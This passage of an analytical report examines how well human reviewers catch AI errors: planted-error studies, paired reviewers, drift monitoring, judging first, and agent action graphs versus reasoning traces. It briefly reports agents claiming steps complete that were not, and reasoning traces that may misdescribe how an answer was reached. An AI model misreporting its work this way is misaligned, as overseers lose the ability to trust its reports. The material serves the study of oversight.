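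Kaufman and Murali also provide a cleaner test of whether finding an error takes longer, because their programmers only had to judge the code, not repair it. Correctly identifying a wrong assertion took 123.0 seconds on average, and wrongly accepting one took 97.1 seconds. The difference is real but much smaller than the near-doubling in the coding tasks, which suggests that repair accounted for a good part of the extra time there. Experience did not predict accuracy in this study, and the coding experiment had only seven advanced programmers, so the evidence that expertise protects a reviewer is weaker than it appears from their 57 percent.

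Reviewers worked under more favourable conditions in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, each from 1 to 5, before seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors, all of which could be checked against the video. The instructions told reviewers to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. Reviewers also rated how far they agreed with the AI. Given random pairs of one planted and one sound score, these ratings would identify the planted score 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Unlike the physicians and programmers, these reviewers had formed their own judgement before they saw the AI's, but the study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so we can't tell how much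 that helped.

### Reviewers of human work miss most errors too

Evidence from scientific journals suggests that people are just as bad at reviewing each other's work, so these results don't count against AI in particular. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. On average, the reviewers reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent. That is about the same as the physicians' best rate and lower than the rate for either group of programmers.

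Reviewers differed a good deal in how many errors they found. The standard deviation for the first paper was 1.9 errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failings in scholarly publishing. It would be at most about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-taught package, and both had only small effects. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

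There are two reasons not to treat these percentages as equivalent. First, the same detection rate per error can protect a journal quite well but patients badly, because a peer reviewer judges a whole paper and can reject it for one fatal flaw. A reviewer with a 30 percent chance of finding each of nine major errors would find at least one of them 96 percent of the time, if the chances were independent. (In practice they aren't, because some reviewers find hardly anything.) A reviewer who rejects a paper after finding three of the errors keeps all nine out of the journal, but a physician who corrects one of four flawed messages still sends the other three.

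The other difference is whether anyone has already checked the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that academic publishing assumes the author has checked the work and answers for it, and that the reviewer gives it a second check. In their experiment, groups of AI agents produced research faster than they could read it, so nobody had done the first check. Peer reviewers who miss two-thirds of the errors are reading work that someone else has usually tried to get right, whereas the claims officer may be the first person to think about the claim.

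### What a detection rate buys

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 percent are wrong, and a reviewer catches 39 percent of the wrong ones, as in the coding experiment. We assume a false alarm rate of 5 percent because that experiment didn't report one.

Of the 100 wrong outputs, the reviewer rejects 39 and approves 61. Of the 900 right ones, the reviewer rejects 45 and approves 855. That leaves 916 approved outputs, of which 61 are wrong, or 6.7 percent. With *p*, *D* and *F* again standing for the share of wrong outputs, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

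Error share among approved outputs = *p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

So review has reduced the error share from 10 percent to 6.7 percent, or about one in 15 approved outputs, assuming that rejected outputs are discarded. If someone corrects all 84 of them and puts them back, the share is 61 in 1,000, or 6.1 percent.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

Odds that an approved output is wrong = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *D*) / (1 − *F*)]

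The first factor depends on the AI and the second on the reviewer. If *D* equals *F*, the second factor is 1, and the error share is the same among approved outputs as among all outputs, however many the reviewer rejects. With the assumed figures, the second factor is 0.61/0.95, or 0.64. For the programmers who judged assertions, it is 0.51/0.739, or 0.69. They detected more errors than the programmers in the coding tasks, but they also rejected so many correct assertions that their review would reduce the same 10 percent error share only to 7.1 percent, and they would reject 235 correct outputs.

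The share of approved payments that were wrong is also a better way to judge the claims officer than her overall accuracy, which was 76 percent in both January and June. In January, eight of the 72 payments she approved were wrong, or 11 percent. In June, 14 of 84 were wrong, or 17 percent.

According to the formula, if 10 percent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 5 percent would need to catch 91 percent of the errors to bring the share of approved outputs that are wrong down to 1 percent. No group of reviewers in these planted-error experiments came close to that. A more accurate AI system helps much more reliably. If *p*, the share of all outputs that are wrong, halves from 10 to 5 percent, the share of approved outputs that are wrong also roughly halves, from 6.7 to 3.3 percent, provided the reviewer stays as alert.

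Real values of *p* are hard to find. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers a 2024 study in which about 7 percent of GPT-4's draft replies to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Current models would presumably do better. The figure also depends on how the reviewer counts errors. In *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, changing only the AI reviewer's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent.

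### Adding a second reviewer

One remedy is to have two people review each output and accept it only if both approve. If the reviewers err independently, the chance that both miss an error is 0.61 × 0.61, or 37 percent, so 37 of the 100 wrong outputs are accepted. Two reviewers also wrongly reject more correct outputs than one does. The chance that both approve a correct output is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90 percent, so 812 of the 900 are accepted. The share of errors among accepted outputs falls to 4.4 percent.

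But misses are not independent if some errors are harder than others. The results for each task in the coding experiment allow a rough check of how much this matters. Among all 385 possible pairs of participants who faced the same silent defect, both members failed to fix it in 152, or 39.5 percent. Independence would predict about 37 percent, so on average a second programmer is only slightly less useful than if misses were independent. The results vary widely by error, though. Both members failed in only three of 66 pairs for the refund error, but in 55 of 66 for the timetable error. A second programmer would usually have fixed the refund error when the first missed it, but would rarely have helped with the timetable error.

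A second reviewer helps less if some errors leave no sign in the output. Two officers who read the same page about the same burst pipe will both approve the wrong excess, because neither has information the other lacks. Suppose 50 of the 100 wrong outputs are like this and every reviewer approves them, while each reviewer catches 39 of the other 50. The first reviewer's detection rate is still 39 percent. The second has only 11 findable errors left and catches about nine of them, so 52 wrong outputs get through. Adding more reviewers could not bring that number below 50.

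In the extreme case, the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first but also rejects some correct outputs that the first one approved. The pair then approves the same 61 wrong outputs and fewer correct ones, so a larger share of the approved outputs is wrong.

| | Wrong outputs approved (of 100) | Right outputs approved (of 900) | Error share among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
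| One reviewer | 61 | 855 | 6.7% |
| Two, with independent misses | 37 | 812 | 4.4% |
| Two, with misses shared as in the coding tasks | 39 | 812 | 4.6% |
| Two, with half the errors invisible to both | 52 | 812 | 6.1% |
| Two, with identical misses | 61 | 812 | 7.0% |

In one test, AI reviewers often missed the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through language models and two commercial review tools. The best of the 11 systems he ranks caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Pooling all the results raised the total to 93. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would be about 0.015 percent, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement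 that the researchers reported every measure they took, and no system flagged that there might be others. I expect people share this weakness to some degree, given how the physicians did with the child's diabetes, but this test measured only software.

A second reviewer also takes as much time as the first, and reviewing time is already scarce. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The calculations suggest that a second person's time is better spent on something other than rereading the same page. For example, an officer who opens the renewal policy can catch errors that the first officer could not have seen.

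### When errors are rare

All these detection rates come from settings where errors were common. Four of the six coding tasks started with defective code, and half of the assertions and four of the 18 patient messages were wrong. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tests whether AI audit tools help researchers review an agent-written paper, planted 36 errors in a single paper. There are reasons to think that a claims officer whose agent is wrong once in 100 cases would catch a smaller share of the errors.

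Alertness may fade after even a single success, as the one fix in 11 suggests. When errors are rare, most objections can also be mistaken. Suppose a reviewer still catches 39 percent of wrong outputs and rejects 5 percent of right ones, but only 1 percent of 1,000 outputs are wrong. She then rejects about four wrong outputs and about 50 right ones, so roughly 93 percent of her objections are mistaken. If she keeps finding that her objections were unfounded, she will probably raise fewer of them, and both her detection rate and her false alarm rate will fall. This happened to the invented officer between January and June. An hour-long experiment gives people little time to learn from their mistaken objections.

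Other differences between experiments and real work suggest that reviewers may catch more errors at work. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that he or she would check more if the work were serious. People at work may also know their material better than someone seeing a function for the first time, and they can ask a colleague.

Experimenters also partly control how hard planted errors are to catch. Litvak found that the models caught his first set too easily, so he made the errors subtler, largely by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. He notes that nobody knows how closely such errors resemble those in real papers. A detection rate of 39 percent therefore depends on the particular errors as much as on the reviewers, and an employer can't assume it would hold in another office.

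Measuring how often reviewers catch errors would take a lot of work where errors are rare. If 1 percent of outputs were wrong, a study would need about 7,100 outputs to get 71 faulty ones, the number in the coding experiment, and someone would have to identify those 71 without relying on the reviewers.

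## Do reviewers notice when the system behind the outputs has gone wrong?

The insurer's agent opened last year's policy for one customer. Suppose an update to the insurer's policy database then makes the search list the oldest document first, so the agent opens the wrong policy for every customer who has renewed. Each page the agent writes looks as ordinary as before. An officer who questions one figure can correct that payment, but to protect the rest she has to realise that the system producing the pages has changed.

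Such changes often begin outside the AI model. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* uses *data drift* for a change in the data a system receives and *model drift* for the decline in performance that follows. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, for example, an agent system that searched clinical notes for side effects did worse in live use than in development, probably because the patients, the record templates and the doctors' writing styles had all changed. The model can also change, because companies that host AI models sometimes update them without notice (*AI Assurance*, 2026). In that source's example, a travel assistant told to list non-stop flights first occasionally fails to do so after an unannounced update, without showing an error message.

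A broken component can be even harder to spot if it makes something disappear. When a hospital record system fails to show an alert, the doctor sees an ordinary screen and has no faulty alert to question. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that defects that stop alerts from appearing can go undetected for long periods, and that a common cause is a change to data codes elsewhere in the software.

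### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system failing while they worked with it. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from the system. The researchers told them it had reached 96 percent accuracy in validation, which may have raised their trust in it.

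The sounds came in four blocks of ten, and the researchers edited the AI's advice to get worse with each block. It was right for nine sounds in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

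Average accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Participants resisted some of the bad advice, since they were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks. But they would have done better without its advice. Some participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse.

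After the experiment, six participants (12.5 percent) said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 percent said they had noticed.

Yet participants must have disagreed with the AI far more often by the end. Each sound had only two possible answers, and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants rejected its advice whenever they answered correctly, which was 58 percent of the time. In the first block, participants were wrong 19 percent of the time on average, and the AI was wrong 10 percent of the time. Even if all their mistakes came from rejecting good advice, and they rejected all the bad advice, they would have disagreed with the AI only 29 percent of the time. Their rate of disagreement therefore at least doubled, but most of them did not report that anything had changed.

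Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people took their disagreements with the AI as a reason to doubt their own judgement. Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, confidence in their own answers fell, although those answers were no less accurate. It also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

The study has several limitations. Although the paper calls the participants physicians, 37.5 percent were final-year medical students. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, though unaided accuracy stayed steady, which is evidence against tiredness as the main cause. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot say how much each fault contributed. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. However, a fall from 90 percent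 to zero within 40 cases is much steeper than most real declines, which should have made it easier to notice.

### What ten cases can show

A person who reviews one case at a time sees too few errors to recognise a trend. Suppose an officer notices 40 percent of single errors, about the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in the coding experiment. While the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the chance that a given case contains an error she notices is 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.04. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60 percent, that chance rises to 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16. The chance that she notices no error in ten cases is then:

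Before the fall: (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

After the fall: (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

So even when the AI makes four times as many errors, she has about a one in six chance of noticing none in ten cases. Noticing one error is only weak evidence that the system has gone wrong, because that often happens when it is working normally.

| Errors noticed in ten cases | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
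|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 17% |
| One | 28% | 33% |
| Two or more | 6% | 49% |

If she raised the alarm whenever she noticed two errors in ten cases, she would miss the fall about half the time and raise a false alarm in 6 percent of normal batches. Even these rates assume that she keeps count and that every error she thinks she sees is real. An officer moving from claim to claim has no particular reason to keep count and may never learn whether her objections were right.

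*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether people learn the correct answers. Students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them in 95 percent of final conversations and the always-wrong one in 61 percent. In a second experiment, where students weren't told the correct answers, the figures were 90 and 89 percent.

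Because those two experiments were run at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third that randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. The final conversation was now about the correct answer each student had been most confident in. With feedback, the always-right assistant talked 67 percent of students out of their correct answer, while the always-wrong one did so with only 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

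Students in the second experiment rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, but followed it just as readily. The conversations were short, the assistant was instructed to persuade, and it was unreliable from the start, so the results are only a rough guide to how people respond to a system that deteriorates. They do suggest that people learn little from repeated contact with a faulty system if nobody tells them the outcomes.

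People can be slow to recover from bad AI advice even when they get feedback. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess problems with AI help and got feedback as they went. Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 percent after the twentieth problem. Over the next five problems, the group's share of good final moves fell from 70 percent to 21 percent, about the same as the AI's accuracy, and it recovered only to 33 percent over the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no similar drop. Of the 48 group members whom Liu compared with their own earlier scores, only four got back to at least 90 percent of those scores.

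People's general impressions of a system's accuracy are no substitute for counting its errors. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who gave a system feedback thought it was less accurate than people who gave none did, regardless of how its accuracy had actually changed.

### Watching many cases at once

The insurer can see a rise in rejections across all its officers that no single officer can see. Suppose 20 officers review ten claims each per day. Each catches 40 percent of wrong recommendations and, as in the earlier calculations, also rejects 5 percent of right ones. While the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the officers reject 8.5 percent of its recommendations, or 17 a day. When its accuracy falls to 60 percent, they reject 19 percent, or 38 a day.

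For one officer, that is a change from about one rejection a day to about two, which she could easily put down to a bad day. Across all 20 officers, the daily average rises from 17 rejections to 38, so the insurer can detect the fall from the total without any officer getting better at spotting errors. If it investigates whenever the total reaches 29, and the officers' decisions are independent, it will raise a false alarm on about one normal day in 300 and detect the fall on about 96 percent of days.

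But rejections rise only if reviewers can see the errors. If the agent opens last year's policy for every customer, the number of rejections may hardly change. To detect that fault, someone has to work out a sample of claims from the original documents. Suppose the insurer does this for 50 randomly chosen claims and finds every error. It would expect five errors when the AI is 90 percent accurate and 20 when it is 60 percent accurate. An alarm set at 12 errors would have about the same false alarm rate as the count of rejections and would detect the fall in accuracy more than 99 percent of the time. The insurer would therefore learn more from working out 50 claims in full than from reviewing 200 on the page.

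Small declines are much harder to detect. If accuracy fell only from 90 to 85 percent, the same check of 50 claims would flag a problem about 6 percent of the time. The insurer would need a larger sample or combined results from several weeks. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that a gradual decline may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring, and cites research that followed four models for two and a half years. The models could stay effective for more than a year after training, but then needed retraining as their performance slowly declined.

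*From model failure to system harm* cites a model, used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration, whose false positives increased over time while the share of its warnings that were right fell. This drift shows up in pooled data, but a doctor who sees a handful of warnings a week would struggle to tell it from ordinary variation. The paper also cautions that an organisation that tracks only how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients may miss delays, extra work, effects on particular groups and problems with a new software version.

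*AI Assurance* recommends continuously running a fixed set of test prompts and tracking the quality of the answers, because monitoring only error messages and slow responses misses this kind of decline. The method suits a hosted model that changes without notice, but it may miss a change in the data. If the insurer's test claims come with their own stored policies, the agent will pass every test while opening the wrong policy for real customers, so an insurer needs both repeated tests and checks on real cases.

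Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can use tools that track changes across many patients. Reviewers could see some of this information too. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) suggests compact charts of a model's performance over time, but only as a subject for research.

### Making reviewers judge first

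*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's answer. One common form requires reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is meant to prevent *anchoring*, in which the first answer people see shifts their later judgement towards it.

Even experts can anchor on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's assessment moved about halfway towards it on average, and further under time pressure. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred to an AI noticeably more often if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

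However, judging first did not help in the heart-sound study, contrary to Schlicker and colleagues' prediction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all four blocks. In the last block, those who judged first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Participants who judged first had formed better answers on their own, then gave some of them up when the AI disagreed. The chess players also chose a move before seeing the advice, but this did not protect them when the AI got worse.

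A face-matching study helps explain why the method can fail. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one condition, participants saw the AI's answer with the photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

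That result combines two opposite effects. People who judged first kept their own correct answer 84 percent of the time when a wrong AI answer contradicted it. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so they saw no disagreement and didn't look again. Because of these shared mistakes, people agreed with a wrong AI answer in 2.8 percent of all decisions when they judged first, compared with 2.1 percent when they saw its answer from the start.

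Other evidence is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with a single decision. It also cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and none of the three forcing methods tested reduced the influence of AI recommendations.

Reports and plans are harder to judge in advance, because a reviewer can't write her own version of every document. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore put the forcing step after people had seen the work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. After giving a first opinion, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen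 if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than those who answered the "what if" question. But none of the three exercises significantly reduced overreliance compared with clicking to proceed. Participants found the combined exercise the most helpful, although it did not work best.

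Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and its results conflict with the simple averages. In this analysis, searching for assumptions is linked to *less* accurate feedback than doing no exercise, and tasks with planted errors appear easier than those without. Both findings reverse the averages. Swapping the codes for right and wrong answers in the adjusted analysis would produce both reversals, but the paper does not discuss this possibility. Until the conflict is resolved, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the assumptions exercise.

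Having reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's may still help when they can do the task well alone and have the material they need. If the claims officer had to calculate the payment before seeing the agent's page, she would need to open the policy in force. The benefit would come largely from that extra document, but the calculation would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

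In the heart-sound study, participants could change their answer as soon as they saw the AI's. Once the AI began to fail, their first answers were better than their final ones. An employer could instead keep the first answer on record and send disagreements to a third person. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and it would still miss mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share.

Independent first answers are also useful for monitoring. An insurer could have officers work out a random one in 20 claims before they see the agent's recommendation, then count how often their answers differ from the agent's. This would give the insurer the sample it needs to detect a fault in the system, with far less work than doing every claim twice. Schlicker and colleagues add that regular independent judgements may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though their experiment did not test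 this.

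## Does seeing the steps the system took help reviewers find errors?

Seeing the steps helps reviewers most when the error changed which steps the system took, or where the data went between them. It helps much less when the steps look sensible and the error is inside one of them. How the steps are presented also matters, since few people can find anything in a raw log.

"Steps" can mean the actions a system took, such as opening files, calling tools and passing on data, or the reasoning trace it wrote before answering. In the insurance case, a record of actions would show that the agent opened the older policy. The reasoning trace might read "the policy gives an excess of £350", which is true of the older policy and would only reassure the claims officer.

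### A graph of what the agent did

Wu and colleagues tested a record of an agent's actions, which they made by turning the traces of finished runs into graphs. Each box in a graph is an operation, such as reading a file or writing to a spreadsheet, and the lines between boxes show where the data went. Clicking on a box shows its inputs, settings and results.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed agent runs in two views. The chat view showed the request, a checklist of completed steps and the agent's output, much as commercial agents do. The other view showed all of this plus the graph. Each person did two or three reviews, for a total of 46, half of them with the graph.

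Participants reached the right verdict in 7 of 23 reviews with the chat view (30 percent) and in 15 of 23 with the graph (65 percent), a statistically significant difference. They also answered more questions about the process correctly, 82 percent against 57. The benefit varied by task:

| Task | What went wrong | Right verdicts, chat view | Right verdicts, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs for a job that requires a base in Europe | The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
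| Sort news articles by topic and send each group to a different place | The request swapped the two destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Save a list of books, with separate fiction and non-fiction lists | The request left out the non-fiction list | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

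In the book task, participants knew from the scenario that there should be three lists, but the graph had only two branches. "There should be a third branch," one of them said. The physicians' misses suggested that omissions are hard to notice in a page of text, but anyone who knew the requirement could see this one in the graph. The swapped articles were similarly visible because the lines led to the wrong destinations.

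The graph for the CV task showed the right sequence of steps. The agent read the CVs, assessed them and recorded the results. Its error was within the assessment step, so participants had to question whether the place existed to find it. In the customer-review task, the graph lacked a connection between the existing reviews and the choice of which ones to add. This was a small clue, and four of the six participants missed it.

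The wrong excess would be more like the CV error, because a graph of the claim would show the agent doing what it should: searching for a policy, opening one and calculating a payment. To find the mistake, the officer would have to click on the search step and notice that it returned two documents.

Wu and colleagues also used screen recordings to see how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 reviews. Those who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who looked only at the output saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the agent had done the job.

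Participants chose how to check, and the more careful ones may have chosen to compare sources, so these figures don't prove that comparing caused the better verdicts. People with the graph were also right more often whether or not they compared sources. Among those who compared, 11 of 13 were right with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Among those who didn't, 4 of 10 were right with the graph and 1 of 13 without it. If people with the graph had compared sources only as often as those without it, about 59 percent would still have been right, so most of the rise from 30 to 65 percent did not depend on more people comparing sources.

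Every run in the study contained an error, which is a serious weakness because Wu and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Some of the improvement could have come from the graph making people more suspicious of any run, though the comment about the third branch shows that at least some participants found the actual fault.

The graphs might also be less reliable in ordinary use. A language model helped produce them from the traces, and the researchers had refined their tool on the same tasks they used in the study. On an unfamiliar task, the model might leave out a step or draw a connection that does not exist, and the reviewer would then have a second AI output to check.

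### A sensible process with a wrong step in it

A flowchart did much worse in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, had answered questions correctly. They used three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was available alongside all three.

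| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

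The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the tasks where Wu and colleagues' graph helped most, the error had changed the shape of the process. But if an agent goes to a sensible website and picks the wrong price, its flowchart looks normal. The comparisons also differed, since Wu and colleagues tested a graph against no graph, whereas everyone in the flowchart study could open the full trace.

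The flowcharts had another weakness, which many real traces share. The researchers drew them by hand from the agent's own account, so they marked a step as complete if the agent reported it complete, even when it wasn't. In an earlier test with the same agent, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

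For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries because these often described actions without evidence that the agent had taken them. A log entry written by the software that carried out an action, such as the path of the file it opened, is better evidence than the model's description of the action.

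Some of an agent's most important choices don't look like steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use an agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

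The researchers therefore built their final design around requirements and assumptions, linking each item to the relevant part of the trace. Another 12 people used both this design and the ordinary trace to judge answers, half of which were wrong. Their accuracy was 77 percent with the new design and 73 percent with the ordinary trace.

That small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. The paper doesn't give the counts, but its averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design, and that they rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new design. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new design, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But those who missed an error were more confident in their mistake with the new design, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The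 researchers suspect that green ticks beside requirements the agent had not met contributed to this. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the designs.

### How a long log hides a fault

If reviewers simply get the raw log, they have to find the relevant entries themselves, and length makes this harder than it might seem. Suppose the log of an insurance claim has 100 entries and the officer reads ten of them at random. If one entry is plainly wrong, she has a 10 percent chance of seeing it. But no single entry reveals the wrong excess. She needs both the entry where the search returned two policies and the entry where the agent opened the older one. The chance that her ten entries include both is:

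(10/100) × (9/99) ≈ 0.009

That is less than 1 percent. A check that the agent never ran is even harder to find, because it has no entry, so she would have to go through the whole log to be sure it was missing.

People don't read at random. The officer could find both entries by searching for the word "policy", but would need some reason to search for it. Developers don't usually read everything either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

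A log also lists events without explaining how they are connected. The developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed said they could see symptoms in the logs, such as a failed command, but had to work out which earlier action caused them. The researchers built a visual display of the trace, and in a controlled study people understood runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with conventional logs. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports that structured explanations designed for failed coding runs did better with human evaluators than a general-purpose language model's explanations.

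These results are encouraging for people who repair agents. But someone diagnosing a failed run already knows there is a fault to find, unlike an officer reviewing a plausible page.

### Why a reasoning trace may not describe the computation

A reasoning trace is much easier to read than a log, but it is weaker evidence of what happened. A language model writes its answer after the trace, so the answer can depend on the trace. The answer can also depend directly on the question, the documents the model received and patterns it learned in training, and the trace need not mention any of these. The insurer's model might arrive at £350 because that is a common excess, and still write a paragraph that cites the policy. Developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers, which a model can produce even when its trace gives a poor account of how it reached them.

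Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the trace by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. In the insurance case, a tester could replace "£350" with "£600" in the trace and let the model continue. If it still recommended £4,850, the figure probably didn't depend on the stated excess. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a trace is weak evidence about the underlying computation when such changes barely affect the answer. It adds that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. For example, the agent handling the claim may have relied on the policy it cited, but that policy was last year's.

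Reviewers often don't see the model's original reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead. They also cite research that found only a loose link between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is correct.

Whether a reasoning trace needs to be an accurate account of what the system did depends on what the reviewer uses it for. Someone checking a mathematical argument can follow it line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. A claims officer who wants to know which policy an agent opened needs the record of its actions, because even a well-argued reasoning trace can't establish that.

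### Do reasoning traces help people reject wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high school graduates in five groups of 25. Each participant judged AI answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. The researchers chose problems that most participants would be unable to solve, so that their verdicts would depend on the material they saw.

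The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, which had produced the answers. The third saw a summary of that trace, the fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

The paper reports accuracy (*A*) and the share of right answers that people accepted (*R*). From these we can work out the share of wrong answers they accepted (*W*), which measures overreliance. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of *R* and 1 − *W*:

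*A* = ½[*R* + (1 − *W*)], so *W* = 1 + *R* − 2*A*

For the full reasoning trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or 55.2 percent.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 | 56.2% |
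| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 | 58.3% |
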